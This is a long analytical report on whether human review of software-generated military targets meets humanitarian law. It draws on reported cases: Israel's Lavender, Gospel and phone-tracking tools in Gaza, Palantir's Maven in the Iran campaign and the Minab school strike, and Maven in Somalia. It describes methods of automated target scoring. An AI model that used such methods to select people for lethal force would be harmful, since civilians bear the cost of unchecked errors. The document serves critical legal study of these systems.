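# Human review of mass automated military targeting under humanitarian law

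## How targets are chosen and which rules apply

Mass automated targeting is the use of software to propose more military targets (buildings, vehicles, people) than a human staff could find unaided. In human review, commanders, intelligence analysts and military lawyers examine those proposals before anyone attacks. Humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, sets the standard for that review. Its main sources are the Geneva Conventions of 1949, their Additional Protocols, and customary rules, which bind states through settled practice whether or not they have joined a treaty. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, contains the main rules on attacks.

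*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces military decision-support software back to the 1970s, when it relied on elaborate decision trees. Developers now train such systems on data to recognise tanks in a video feed or patterns in intercepted messages. The newer development is speed, as in the American project described in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026). In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text says AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing on it, and raise the tempo of operations.

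### One target's path through the cycle

Armed forces choose targets in stages. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how staffs begin with a pool of candidates and narrow it by repeatedly applying political, operational, intelligence and legal criteria. Soldiers call this the targeting cycle, and NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, divides it into six phases. A warehouse that may hold enemy rockets will serve as the example.

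In the first phase, before anyone has noticed the warehouse, the North Atlantic Council, NATO's political governing body, approves "target sets", broad groups of functionally linked things such as an enemy's ammunition supply, and the commander sets objectives and guidance. In the second phase, target development, analysts locate and describe the warehouse, establish its purpose and assess its importance to the enemy. If the file is good enough, the warehouse goes on a list of candidates. Intelligence staff then check the accuracy of the evidence, in a step called quality control. The Target Validation Board, chaired by the commander or a delegate with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff, then decides whether the warehouse is a lawful target and whether striking it fits the commander's aims and the rules of engagement. If so, the warehouse goes on the joint target list,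 or on a restricted list if the commander wants to limit how or when forces may hit it. Protected places go on a no-strike list.

In the third phase, specialists work out which weapon would achieve the effect and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. NATO has no estimation method of its own and uses the American one. It treats the estimate as an aid to the commander's judgement, so even when the expected damage falls within approved levels, the commander must decide for each target whether the harm would be excessive. In the fourth phase, the commander gives final approval to a prioritised list of targets. In the fifth, the air, land or naval component plans the mission and carries it out. Before firing, the crew must have positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty about the target's function and location, and they should call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target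 is not a military one. In the sixth phase, staff measure the damage, track civilian casualties and recommend whether to strike again.

NATO requires formal records of targeting decisions and the advice behind them, especially in the second and fourth phases. It also warns its staffs that calling something a "target" does not determine whether attacking it is lawful. Someone must still make a legal assessment before any engagement.

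### Planned and short-notice strikes

The warehouse went through deliberate targeting, in which staffs develop and validate a known target, then schedule the strike or hold it ready on call. A rocket launcher that drives out of the warehouse at noon and will be gone by one o'clock calls for dynamic targeting, which covers targets that staffs did not detect, locate or select in time for the deliberate process. NATO associates dynamic targeting with the current 24-hour period. Some dynamic targets were already on the target list and have suddenly come into view. Others are wholly unexpected, and staffs must develop, validate and prioritise them on the spot.

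Dynamic targeting follows a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) describes it as a process rather than a type of mission. The distinction is useful because the same aircraft may do both kinds of targeting on one sortie. In dynamic targeting, attackers have less time to learn about the target. American joint doctrine of 2018, which Sari quotes, acknowledges that such targets "might not be characterized to the same level of detail before execution", and NATO accepts that a commander may have to take more risk when a target is fleeting. The same legal rules apply to both kinds of targeting, but the time available affects how much the attacker can check. Armies and their critics disagree about how far the attacker may let time pressure limit those checks.

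### Where software enters

Sari finds automated tools at every stage of the targeting cycle but no system that performs the whole cycle. Target discovery suits machines best, because it requires correlating more material than analysts can read or watch. Project Maven, an American military programme, applies computer vision to drone video and satellite images to detect, classify and track objects. Other tools compare a candidate's technical or physical signature with the features of a known category, rank targets by priority, or check a nomination against a second source, for instance by confirming that a flagged telephone is at a given address. MetaConstellation, a commercial platform from Palantir, draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media. Wood and colleagues report Palantir's claim that the platform can alert users whenever conditions they have defined are met. Sari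 writes that quality control has been harder to automate, because assessing whether intelligence is credible usually requires qualitative judgement that formal rules do not easily capture.

The problems with human review arise because the steps that propose targets have sped up more than the step that checks whether those proposals are credible.

Software has also added a step. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, points out that established procedures mostly assume a soldier who meets the target face to face. If commanders have declared all members of an armed group to be lawful targets, the soldier has to decide only whether the person belongs to the group. If they have named one individual, the soldier has to decide only whether the person is that individual. When a system works from data about a population, both questions must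 be answered. The system first uses records to classify someone as a member of the group, and a person or machine must later find and identify that same individual. An error at either step can kill a civilian, even if the other step was done carefully.

### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

Most of the software described so far is for decision support, which means it proposes or ranks targets, or estimates harm, and leaves the decision to attack to a person. By contrast, the American defence department's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses nearly the same words. So does the chair of the United Nations expert group on such weapons, whose June 2026 draft adds "identify" to "select" and "engage". The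 idea is older than machine learning. The Phalanx, a ship's gun in service since 1980, detects, tracks and fires on incoming missiles without operator input during the engagement.

Sari distinguishes autonomous weapons from decision-support systems by their physical effect. An autonomous weapon applies force itself, so the law on weapons governs it. A decision-support system produces an assessment or a recommendation, and at least one human decision always comes between that output and the use of force. A person therefore remains formally in charge by definition, but the definition sets no standard for the quality of the decision. An officer who approves every proposal without opening the file is still using a decision-support system. Sari accepts that some automated processes may reduce the operator's role to confirmation. Dorsey and Bo (2025) go further in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems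 in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, arguing from reports of Israeli practice since October 2023 that these tools are now used in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that this can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions of legal weight.

Which of the two classes a weapon belongs to depends on how its operators are ordered to use it as well as how it is built. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Anduril's Altius, a drone that can reportedly fly a whole mission by itself. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each engagement. American policy also recognises an intermediate class, the semi-autonomous weapon, which may engage only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The directive's examples are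 narrow, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. It does not specify how narrowly the operator must define the group, or what should happen if the formation scatters while the drones are on their way.

These categories are under revision. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The April 2026 doctrine describes a future move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements can be true, since the official was describing current practice.

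### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Three rules of Additional Protocol I govern the choice of a target, whoever or whatever proposed it.

The first rule is distinction. Under Article 48, the parties to a conflict must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Article 51 prohibits attacks on civilians, except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warehouse full of rockets meets this test, but it probably no longer does once the enemy has emptied it and left for good, even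 if the original target file was sound. If there is doubt about whether an object that normally serves civilians is contributing to military action, it is presumed not to be.

Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected civilian death, injury and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The treaty gives no formula for weighing the two. An attack expected to kill civilians can be lawful under this rule, but there is no number of deaths below which an attack is automatically permitted.

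Article 57 requires precautions to apply both principles before and during an attack. Under the duty of verification, those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the objectives are neither civilians nor civilian objects (Article 57(2)(a)(i)). They must also choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, refrain from launching a disproportionate attack, cancel or suspend an attack if the facts turn out differently, and give effective advance warning where civilians may be affected, unless circumstances do not permit. Where several targets would yield a similar advantage, they must choose the one whose attack is expected to endanger civilians least. Much of the later argument depends on the word "feasible", which means practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account.

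As Sari notes, the proportionality rule applies only to attacks directed at military objectives, so verification has to come before the proportionality assessment. If the warehouse turns out to be a flour store, there is no military advantage to weigh against the deaths.

### The reasonable commander

Proportionality depends on the harm an attacker expects and the advantage he anticipates. Courts therefore judge the decision on the information available when the commander made it, not on what investigators found later. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg reasoned this way in 1948 when it acquitted General Lothar Rendulic of one charge, the devastation of Finnmark in northern Norway. The tribunal did not hold his mistake against him because he had honestly concluded, from what he knew, that a Soviet advance made the devastation necessary.

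Under the modern test, a commander must be reasonable as well as honest. In 2003, in the case of Stanislav Galić, a commander of the forces besieging Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers call this the "reasonable commander" test. It protects an officer who strikes a warehouse after proper checks and later learns that families had moved into the cellar overnight, but not one who deliberately avoided finding out. NATO holds attackers to the facts available to them and those "they should reasonably have obtained". The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor wrote in its 2000 report, in a passage quoted by Wolf, that commanders must set up an effective system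 for gathering and evaluating intelligence on potential targets. By the same reasoning, a commander who relies on a program's output would have to answer for what he could have learned about how often the program errs.

Critics find the "reasonable military commander" test too lenient on soldiers, because it measures a commander against other commanders. The committee on the NATO bombing acknowledged in the same report that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would be unlikely to put the same values on military advantage and civilian injury, but it chose the test anyway. Defenders reply that a standard usable in war must draw on the judgment of someone who has made decisions under those conditions. That reply is fair for weighing values but weaker for establishing facts, because the quality of a commander's information depends on how much checking the armed force has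 organised.

### Who is bound, and by what

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did neither. Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey are also not parties. These states are still bound by customary law, which has similar central rules. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law lists distinction, proportionality and precautions as custom, with verification as Rule 16. The American government accepts that distinction and proportionality bind it, although it criticised the study's method in 2006. Israel's Supreme Court applied both principles as custom in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings. Sari treats the customary rule on verification as established, while Wolf writes that it is "likely" custom both in wars between states and in wars against armed groups.

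That last point matters even for states that have joined the Protocol, because it applies chiefly to international conflicts. It normally doesn't cover a campaign against an insurgent group on the territory of a consenting government, so the attacking state's targeting duties there come largely from customary law. Some NATO members have joined the Protocol and others have not. NATO cites Article 57 in its common doctrine and leaves each nation to interpret the law that applies to it.

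### What military lawyers do

Article 82 of the Protocol obliges states to ensure that legal advisers are available, when necessary, to advise commanders at the appropriate level on applying the Conventions and the Protocol, and on how to instruct troops in them. The ICRC study lists a similar duty as customary law. In NATO practice, legal advisers take part in targeting from the beginning. They review proposed targets, support the validation board, tell the commander what the rules of engagement and domestic law permit, and may ask for more intelligence before giving an opinion. The commander remains responsible for targeting.

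The article does not require a lawyer to sign off on each strike, and it does not make the lawyer's advice binding. The phrases "when necessary" and "at the appropriate level" would cover a lawyer who reads every target file, but they might also cover one who approves a category of targets once a week and is otherwise on call.

The targeting cycle already includes both aggregate assessment, a single judgement covering many targets, and strike-level review, the human examination of one proposed target or attack. The North Atlantic Council makes an aggregate assessment when it approves a target set. The board carries out strike-level review when it examines the warehouse, and so does the crew when it looks at the warehouse a last time before release. Software multiplies the number of proposed targets, while the number of analysts, lawyers and commanders stays roughly the same. Can strike-level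 review still work at that volume? Where it cannot, may aggregate assessment replace it, or only support it?

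## What is known about mass targeting in Gaza, Iran and Somalia

Most public evidence about how armies review software-generated targets comes from Israel's war in Gaza since October 2023, the American air campaign against Iran in 2026, and American strikes in Somalia after late 2017. What is known about the Israeli systems comes largely from officers who spoke to journalists anonymously. The main sources on Iran are officials who described an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. The evidence on Somalia is a monitoring group's count of strikes and deaths, with no record of which strikes used AI.

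### Scoring people in Gaza

In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, published an article by Yuval Abraham about a system called Lavender. Abraham had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it could become a target. The system flagged as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war.

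Human Rights Watch inferred how such a tool probably works from a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence division. He described software that the military first used in Gaza in 2021 to rate people on their suspected association with militant groups. Human Rights Watch believes this tool is either Lavender or another built on the same technology. The software uses a method called positive-unlabelled learning. Developers start with records of people whom the military already suspects of belonging to an armed group (the "positives"). Everyone else in the data is unlabelled, including civilians and any members of the group whom the military has not yet found. The algorithm finds characteristics that the positives share, then searches the rest of the population for people who resemble them.

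A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, suggests which characteristics Lavender might use. He described a "target machine" that could treat someone as more suspicious for sharing a chat group with a suspected militant, or for repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Civilians may also change phones and addresses repeatedly because war has displaced them. Nobody outside the military knows how much weight Lavender gives to these characteristics, or whether its developers corrected for displacement.

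Training data of this kind contain no confirmed civilians, so developers cannot calculate an error rate directly from them, and someone has to check a sample by hand. According to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the people Lavender had flagged about two weeks into the war, and judged about 90% of them to be affiliated with Hamas. The army then authorised officers to adopt the system's lists wholesale.

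The reported error of about 10% is therefore the army staff's own estimate of the wrong share, the fraction of flagged people who were not lawful targets. If it held across all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake. That isn't an estimate of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone whom Lavender flagged. The number of mistakes is also uncertain, because a lower threshold would have let in weaker matches and probably raised the wrong share. The staff also checked the sample against the army's existing intelligence, so they would have missed any errors in that intelligence.

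Officers told Abraham that they spent roughly 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The armed groups do not use women as fighters, so a woman's name meant the machine had made a mistake. The check would not catch a male civilian whom the machine had wrongly marked as a fighter. The officers also said that the number of civil ​ians a strike was permitted to kill was set in advance.

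### Buildings, homes and phones

Another system, which the Israeli military calls the Gospel, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Human Rights Watch found articles from 2020 and 2023 on the military's website that describe an algorithm-based tool of this kind, and the 2023 article names the Gospel. Less is known about how it works than about how Lavender works, though Human Rights Watch thinks it probably uses the same learning method. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, told the Israeli news site Ynet in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the system produced 100 in a day.

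Abraham had written about the Gospel in +972 Magazine in November 2023. One of his sources compared the work to a factory, where staff followed a checklist, had no time to study a target in depth, and felt that superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. The target categories in media reports include military sites, tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Intelligence analysts quoted in those reports describe power targets as civilian structures, attacked to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. If they are right, the problem with these targets began when someone defined the category, before software proposed any buildings. Confirming that a tower block fitted the category would not have shown a reviewer whether it contributed to military action.

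The third tool, Where's Daddy?, tracks the phones of people already marked as targets and alerts operators when one of them enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm any other technical details. The military thus used different programs for Wolf's two questions about population data. It used Lavender to assess whether someone belonged to the group, and Where's Daddy? to help identify whether the person now in view was that individual and where they were.

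A phone is weak evidence of where a particular person is. People in a war zone swap handsets and change numbers, and Human Rights Watch argues that neither cell-tower data nor a phone's GPS is accurate enough by itself to show that a particular person is in a particular building. Officers told Abraham that time could pass between the alert and the bomb, and that the army sometimes hit a house after the target had left. Even if the target had been classified correctly, such a strike would have killed only the other people in the house.

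Another tool estimates how many civilians remain in an area. It divides Gaza into 620 blocks, and journalists who saw it in October 2023 described a map that coloured each block by how many of its residents had left. The map used data from more than a million tracked phones. Israeli officers said it helped the military decide what it could do in a given place and which weapons to use. But cell-tower triangulation gives only an approximate position, and by then Gaza had little electricity and a badly damaged phone network. The tool could therefore count a family as gone when their phones were dead. An undercount for a block, unlike an error in one target file, affects the harm estimate for every target in that block.

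### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military rejects much of this account. In a statement to the press in April 2024, it denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It called the tool a "database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and described its information systems as aids for analysts. It said its directives require analysts to examine each proposed target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own further restrictions. The military also says its targeting process includes legal review.

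Some of this disagreement arises because the officers were describing what they and their colleagues did, while the military was mostly describing what its rules require. The directives may well require an independent examination, but an officer with hundreds of names to clear may still have given each one 20 seconds.

The two accounts conflict more directly about what the software does. The military calls it a plain database, but the presentation from its own Unit 8200 described machine learning "for finding new terrorists", which is hard to reconcile with that description. The military's best reply is that finding a candidate differs from confirming one, and that the software supplies leads while analysts decide which of them are militants. Whether that defence succeeds depends on how much the analysts did, so the dispute over the 20 seconds matters here too.

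Sources other than the +972 interviews support the existence of a scoring tool, the Gospel and a phone-tracking alert. The 37,000 names, the 10% error rate, the 20-second reviews and the check on the target's sex remain uncorroborated. The Guardian published the officers' accounts on the same day, but it received them from +972, so its article is not an independent source for the numbers. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the Israeli army used its digital tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. Without that information, nobody outside the military can say how many deaths in Gaza followed from a Lavender score.

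### A thousand targets a day in Iran

The United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. This rate does not measure how long people spent reviewing each target, since staffs had prepared targets beforehand and many people worked in parallel.

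Michael "Erik" Kurilla, the retired general who oversaw the American bombing of Iran in 2025, said in a talk at Vanderbilt University that US Central Command had built a system for striking over a thousand targets every 24 hours, "with the capacity to do even more". His successor, Admiral Brad Cooper, was using the same system in 2026. Lyngaas's CNN report *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* contrasts this with Afghanistan around 2010, where, by Kurilla's account, the military's limited ability to gather and analyse data slowed operations. Lyngaas notes that more data also created a need for more people to review and approve potential targets.

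Palantir's Maven Smart System was the software at the centre of the campaign. It combines more than 150 data inputs and sits between the raw intelligence and the later stages of human review. In a video that Palantir released in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed the software identifying possible military targets and moving them into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. Staff had previously done this by hand across eight or nine separate systems. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that drawing up lists of proposed targets, including an assessment of how each served the operation's objectives, had taken hours in past conflicts. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes.

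The campaign also used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Multiple sources familiar with the operations told CNN that AI tools such as Claude sifted the data far faster than people could and flagged potential targets for commanders. They did not say how many of the thousand targets were first flagged this way, or how often staff rejected a flagged target. The Pentagon and Anthropic have since gone to court after the company insisted on limits on the military's use of its technology.

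American officials have consistently said that humans make the targeting decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," and said AI was not making lethal decisions. A Pentagon official told CNN that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool. Nobody has produced evidence that software launched a strike in Iran without human approval. The official statements leave out how long people spent on each target and what they looked at. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, and by extension on the output of any AI system involved. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 were more sceptical, saying that human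 approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Reported death tolls differ. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, gives the count of 156 that the general prosecutor in Minab announced in early April. The dead were 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, the unborn child of a pregnant teacher, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. In March, ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026)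 gave a higher toll of 168 students and 14 teachers, and CNN attributes a figure of at least 168 children to Iranian state media. The prosecutor's itemised count is easier to check than those totals, though it too comes from a party to the war.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and American databases still listed the site as a Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that the school had separate walls and entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes to the site and logged them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. The American government therefore had the correct information for about seven years, but it did not reach the people who chose targets.

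It is unclear which images the targeting officials saw. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a New York Times finding that they relied on satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. Imagery of that age would date from around 2019, but commercial images from before then showed a playground. The officials' imagery may have been older than reported, or they may not have recognised what was in it. The difference matters for human review because a newer image would have solved the first problem, while the second required a more careful look.

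The file entered Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Officials directly involved in the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven's AI. The officials said it was unclear why those personnel had expected it to flag stale information or contradictions in the underlying intelligence. The weakness was in quality control, which people seem to have assumed Maven was doing. Sari found this step harder to automate than target discovery.

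A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for detecting faulty intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government was primarily responsible for the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract provides. Both accounts can be true, since Maven may have worked as specified while staff believed it performed a check that it did not. After the strike, according to a person familiar with the matter, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The same person said these functions had already caught some anomalies, which, if true, means that other target files besides Minab's also contained problems.

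Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation units, whose specialists map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess who is likely to be there and develop less dangerous ways to strike. The cuts reduced several of these teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's own team from ten to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such a review was not mandatory but had become routine, and the officials attributed its absence both to the cuts and to a decision to keep the group out of planning. A review would have had someone check the file for civilians, but the officials could not say whether it would have caught the error.

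The time pressure came from the plan of attack. The building had stood in the same place for years and, unlike a mobile rocket launcher, was not going to move. The officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets. A smaller or later assault would have left more time to compare the building's file with a current image.

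Several bodies have examined the strike, and some have made more public than others. In March 2026 people briefed on a preliminary Pentagon inquiry told the New York Times that Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. As of September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility, according to the Los Angeles Times. ARY News had overstated the March account by reporting that the Pentagon accepted responsibility. In July President Trump said he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

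In September a United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had not taken every feasible step to confirm that the school in Minab was a military target. The mission considered this worse than negligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both in Minab and in a separate strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people. The finding is not binding, and the US defence department declined to comment on it.

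Officials say the full Pentagon inquiry has been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that in mid-October 2026 senior officials intended to withhold the findings until after the November elections at the earliest, though they had not settled the timing. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would compel the report's release, and the House version would give the Pentagon 30 days after completion to hand it to the Armed Services Committee.

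When Lyngaas wrote for CNN, it was still unclear whether AI had played a part. Bloomberg's later investigation supports only the limited conclusion that people trusted the software to catch an error and it did not. It offers no evidence that an algorithm mistook a school for a barracks, because the false label was in the database before Maven handled the file. Newspapers around the world have repeated the finding of over-reliance, but nearly all of them cite Bloomberg, whose sources on this point are unnamed officials. Until the Pentagon publishes its report, the finding rests on one line of evidence, though a detailed one from people close to the inquiry.

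### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven was in use years before the war with Iran, in a simpler form that applied image recognition to drone footage. Google was the first technology partner. It withdrew in 2018 after protests about its role, and Palantir replaced it. In November 2026 Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm from military action, published a study of the programme's first years. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) takes the starting date from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which dates the system's arrival at Baledogle airbase in Somalia to December 2017.

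Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), reports 64 strikes in the earlier period and 153 in the later one. The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, and the share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

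The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. The earlier period had about 0.39 recorded civilian deaths per strike. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The other 19 of the 79 deaths would reflect strikes becoming deadlier for civilians, but that part of the change is less certain. One in seven of the 64 earlier strikes is about nine, and one in five of the 153 later strikes is about 31. With numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance, and one or two unusually deadly strikes could change the death rate considerably.

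The rules for American strikes in Somalia also changed shortly before Maven arrived. In 2017 President Trump designated part of the country an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened the requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and private contractors came to play a larger part. Each of these changes could increase both the number of strikes and the danger of each one, with or without Maven. At the time, the Soufan Center, a security research organisation, linked the faster pace of strikes to the looser rules. Maven was absent for the first eleven months of 2017, yet the center counted 31 publicly reported American strikes that year, already a record. It counted 45 by mid-December 2018.

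Shabibi acknowledges these other factors. Because the Pentagon classifies which strikes used Maven, he thinks it is nearly impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The headline of the version in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), could be read as making a stronger claim. His main finding is that he saw no evidence in Somalia for advocates' claim that such systems make targeting more accurate and spare civilians. The figures support that finding, but they do not show that Maven caused additional deaths. A better test would compare strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules, but only the Pentagon has the records to do this. Palantir, asked for comment, said that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

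The American military also disputes how many civilians it killed. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command maintained that hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade had caused two civilian casualties, a woman and a child near El Buur in April 2018. Internal command documents obtained by the outlet list seven reports of American and allied attacks in the first half of 2019, with at least 18 civilians allegedly killed or wounded. Airwars counts alleged strikes and reported deaths, so its figures also depend on how thorough local reporting is.

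According to Manson's book, the early models detected objects in new terrain and uncertain conditions with an accuracy below 30%, and at times below 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars of the time. Manson writes that the operational risks of a mistake were lower there, by which she means the risks to the programme. That may have been one reason to try out an immature system in a war that few people were watching.

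The study includes one strike that can be traced to a Maven detection, although it took place in Syria. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and he lost his right arm. The American military rejected his claim, and it has not released the results of a second review. The software appears to have detected the vehicle correctly, but people had to decide who was in it, and it remains unknown what anyone checked between the detection and the order to fire.

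### The reported cases side by side

| System | Volume | Reported review | Source | What is disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender, Gaza | Up to 37,000 people flagged | About 20 seconds each, mainly to confirm the target was male | +972 Magazine; Human Rights Watch on the method | The military denies that it identifies militants and says analysts examine each target independently |
| The Gospel, Gaza | 100 targets a day, according to Kochavi | Work by checklist, according to an officer; analysts and legal review, according to the military | +972 Magazine; Human Rights Watch | Depth of the checks; whether "power targets" were military objectives |
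| Where's Daddy?, Gaza | Unknown | Unknown | +972 Magazine; Human Rights Watch | Whether a phone's location shows where its owner is |
| Maven Smart System, Iran | Over 1,000 targets struck in 24 hours | Several stages of human review, after software prepared lists in minutes | Los Angeles Times; Lyngaas | Whether over-reliance on Maven contributed to the Minab strike |
| Early Maven, Somalia | 153 alleged strikes in two years, up from 64; number using Maven classified | Unknown | Shabibi; Bot Mutiny | Whether Maven contributed to the rise in civilian deaths; the number of deaths |

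## What the law requires for each attack

An official who promises "case-by-case review" of targets may mean any of four tasks. Humanitarian law requires only two of them every time.

Someone must decide that a kind of target is lawful, for example that enemy rocket launchers are military objectives. A commander can decide this once for a whole campaign, and no rule requires repeating the decision for each launcher. A general decision is most useful for things that are military by nature, and much less useful for things that become military through use. A school is a lawful target only while it is serving the enemy's military action, so a general decision about schools cannot settle the status of a particular school.

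Someone must also verify that the object in view is of the approved kind, for example that it is a launcher and not a lorry. Article 57 requires this for every target, as far as feasible. The attacker must then assess proportionality for each attack, because the expected harm and advantage depend on where the target is and who is near it.

The remaining task is legal advice, which Article 82 does not require for every strike. A strike can be lawful even if no lawyer has reviewed it, and an army that has a lawyer read every file can still break the law if nobody checks the facts.

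### The argument for human review of every target

The case for putting a person in front of every proposed target can be set out in five steps:

1. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify "the objectives to be attacked".
2. An objective is a particular person or object.
3. So the attacker must determine something about each person or object.
4. A human must make that determination.
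5. So a human must review each target.

Nobody disputes the wording of Article 57, and customary law contains a similar rule. But the wording limits what the argument can prove, because "everything feasible" describes an effort, not a result. An attacker who takes every feasible step and still hits the wrong building has not broken this rule. One version of the ICRC's draft would have obliged attackers to "ensure" that they had duly identified their objectives as military, but Sari recounts that the diplomatic conference that negotiated the Protocol rejected this as unrealistic.

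### Particular targets, not categories

The claim that an objective is a particular person or object has strong support. Sari finds this focus on individual targets throughout the drafting history. The ICRC's 1958 draft rules required attackers to make sure that "the objective, or objectives, to be attacked" were military and "duly identified", and its 1973 commentary called for identification "in a given case". National manuals have the same focus. The American manual instructs attackers to confirm that the person or object is the intended target, and the Norwegian one requires a planned operation to locate "the right person".

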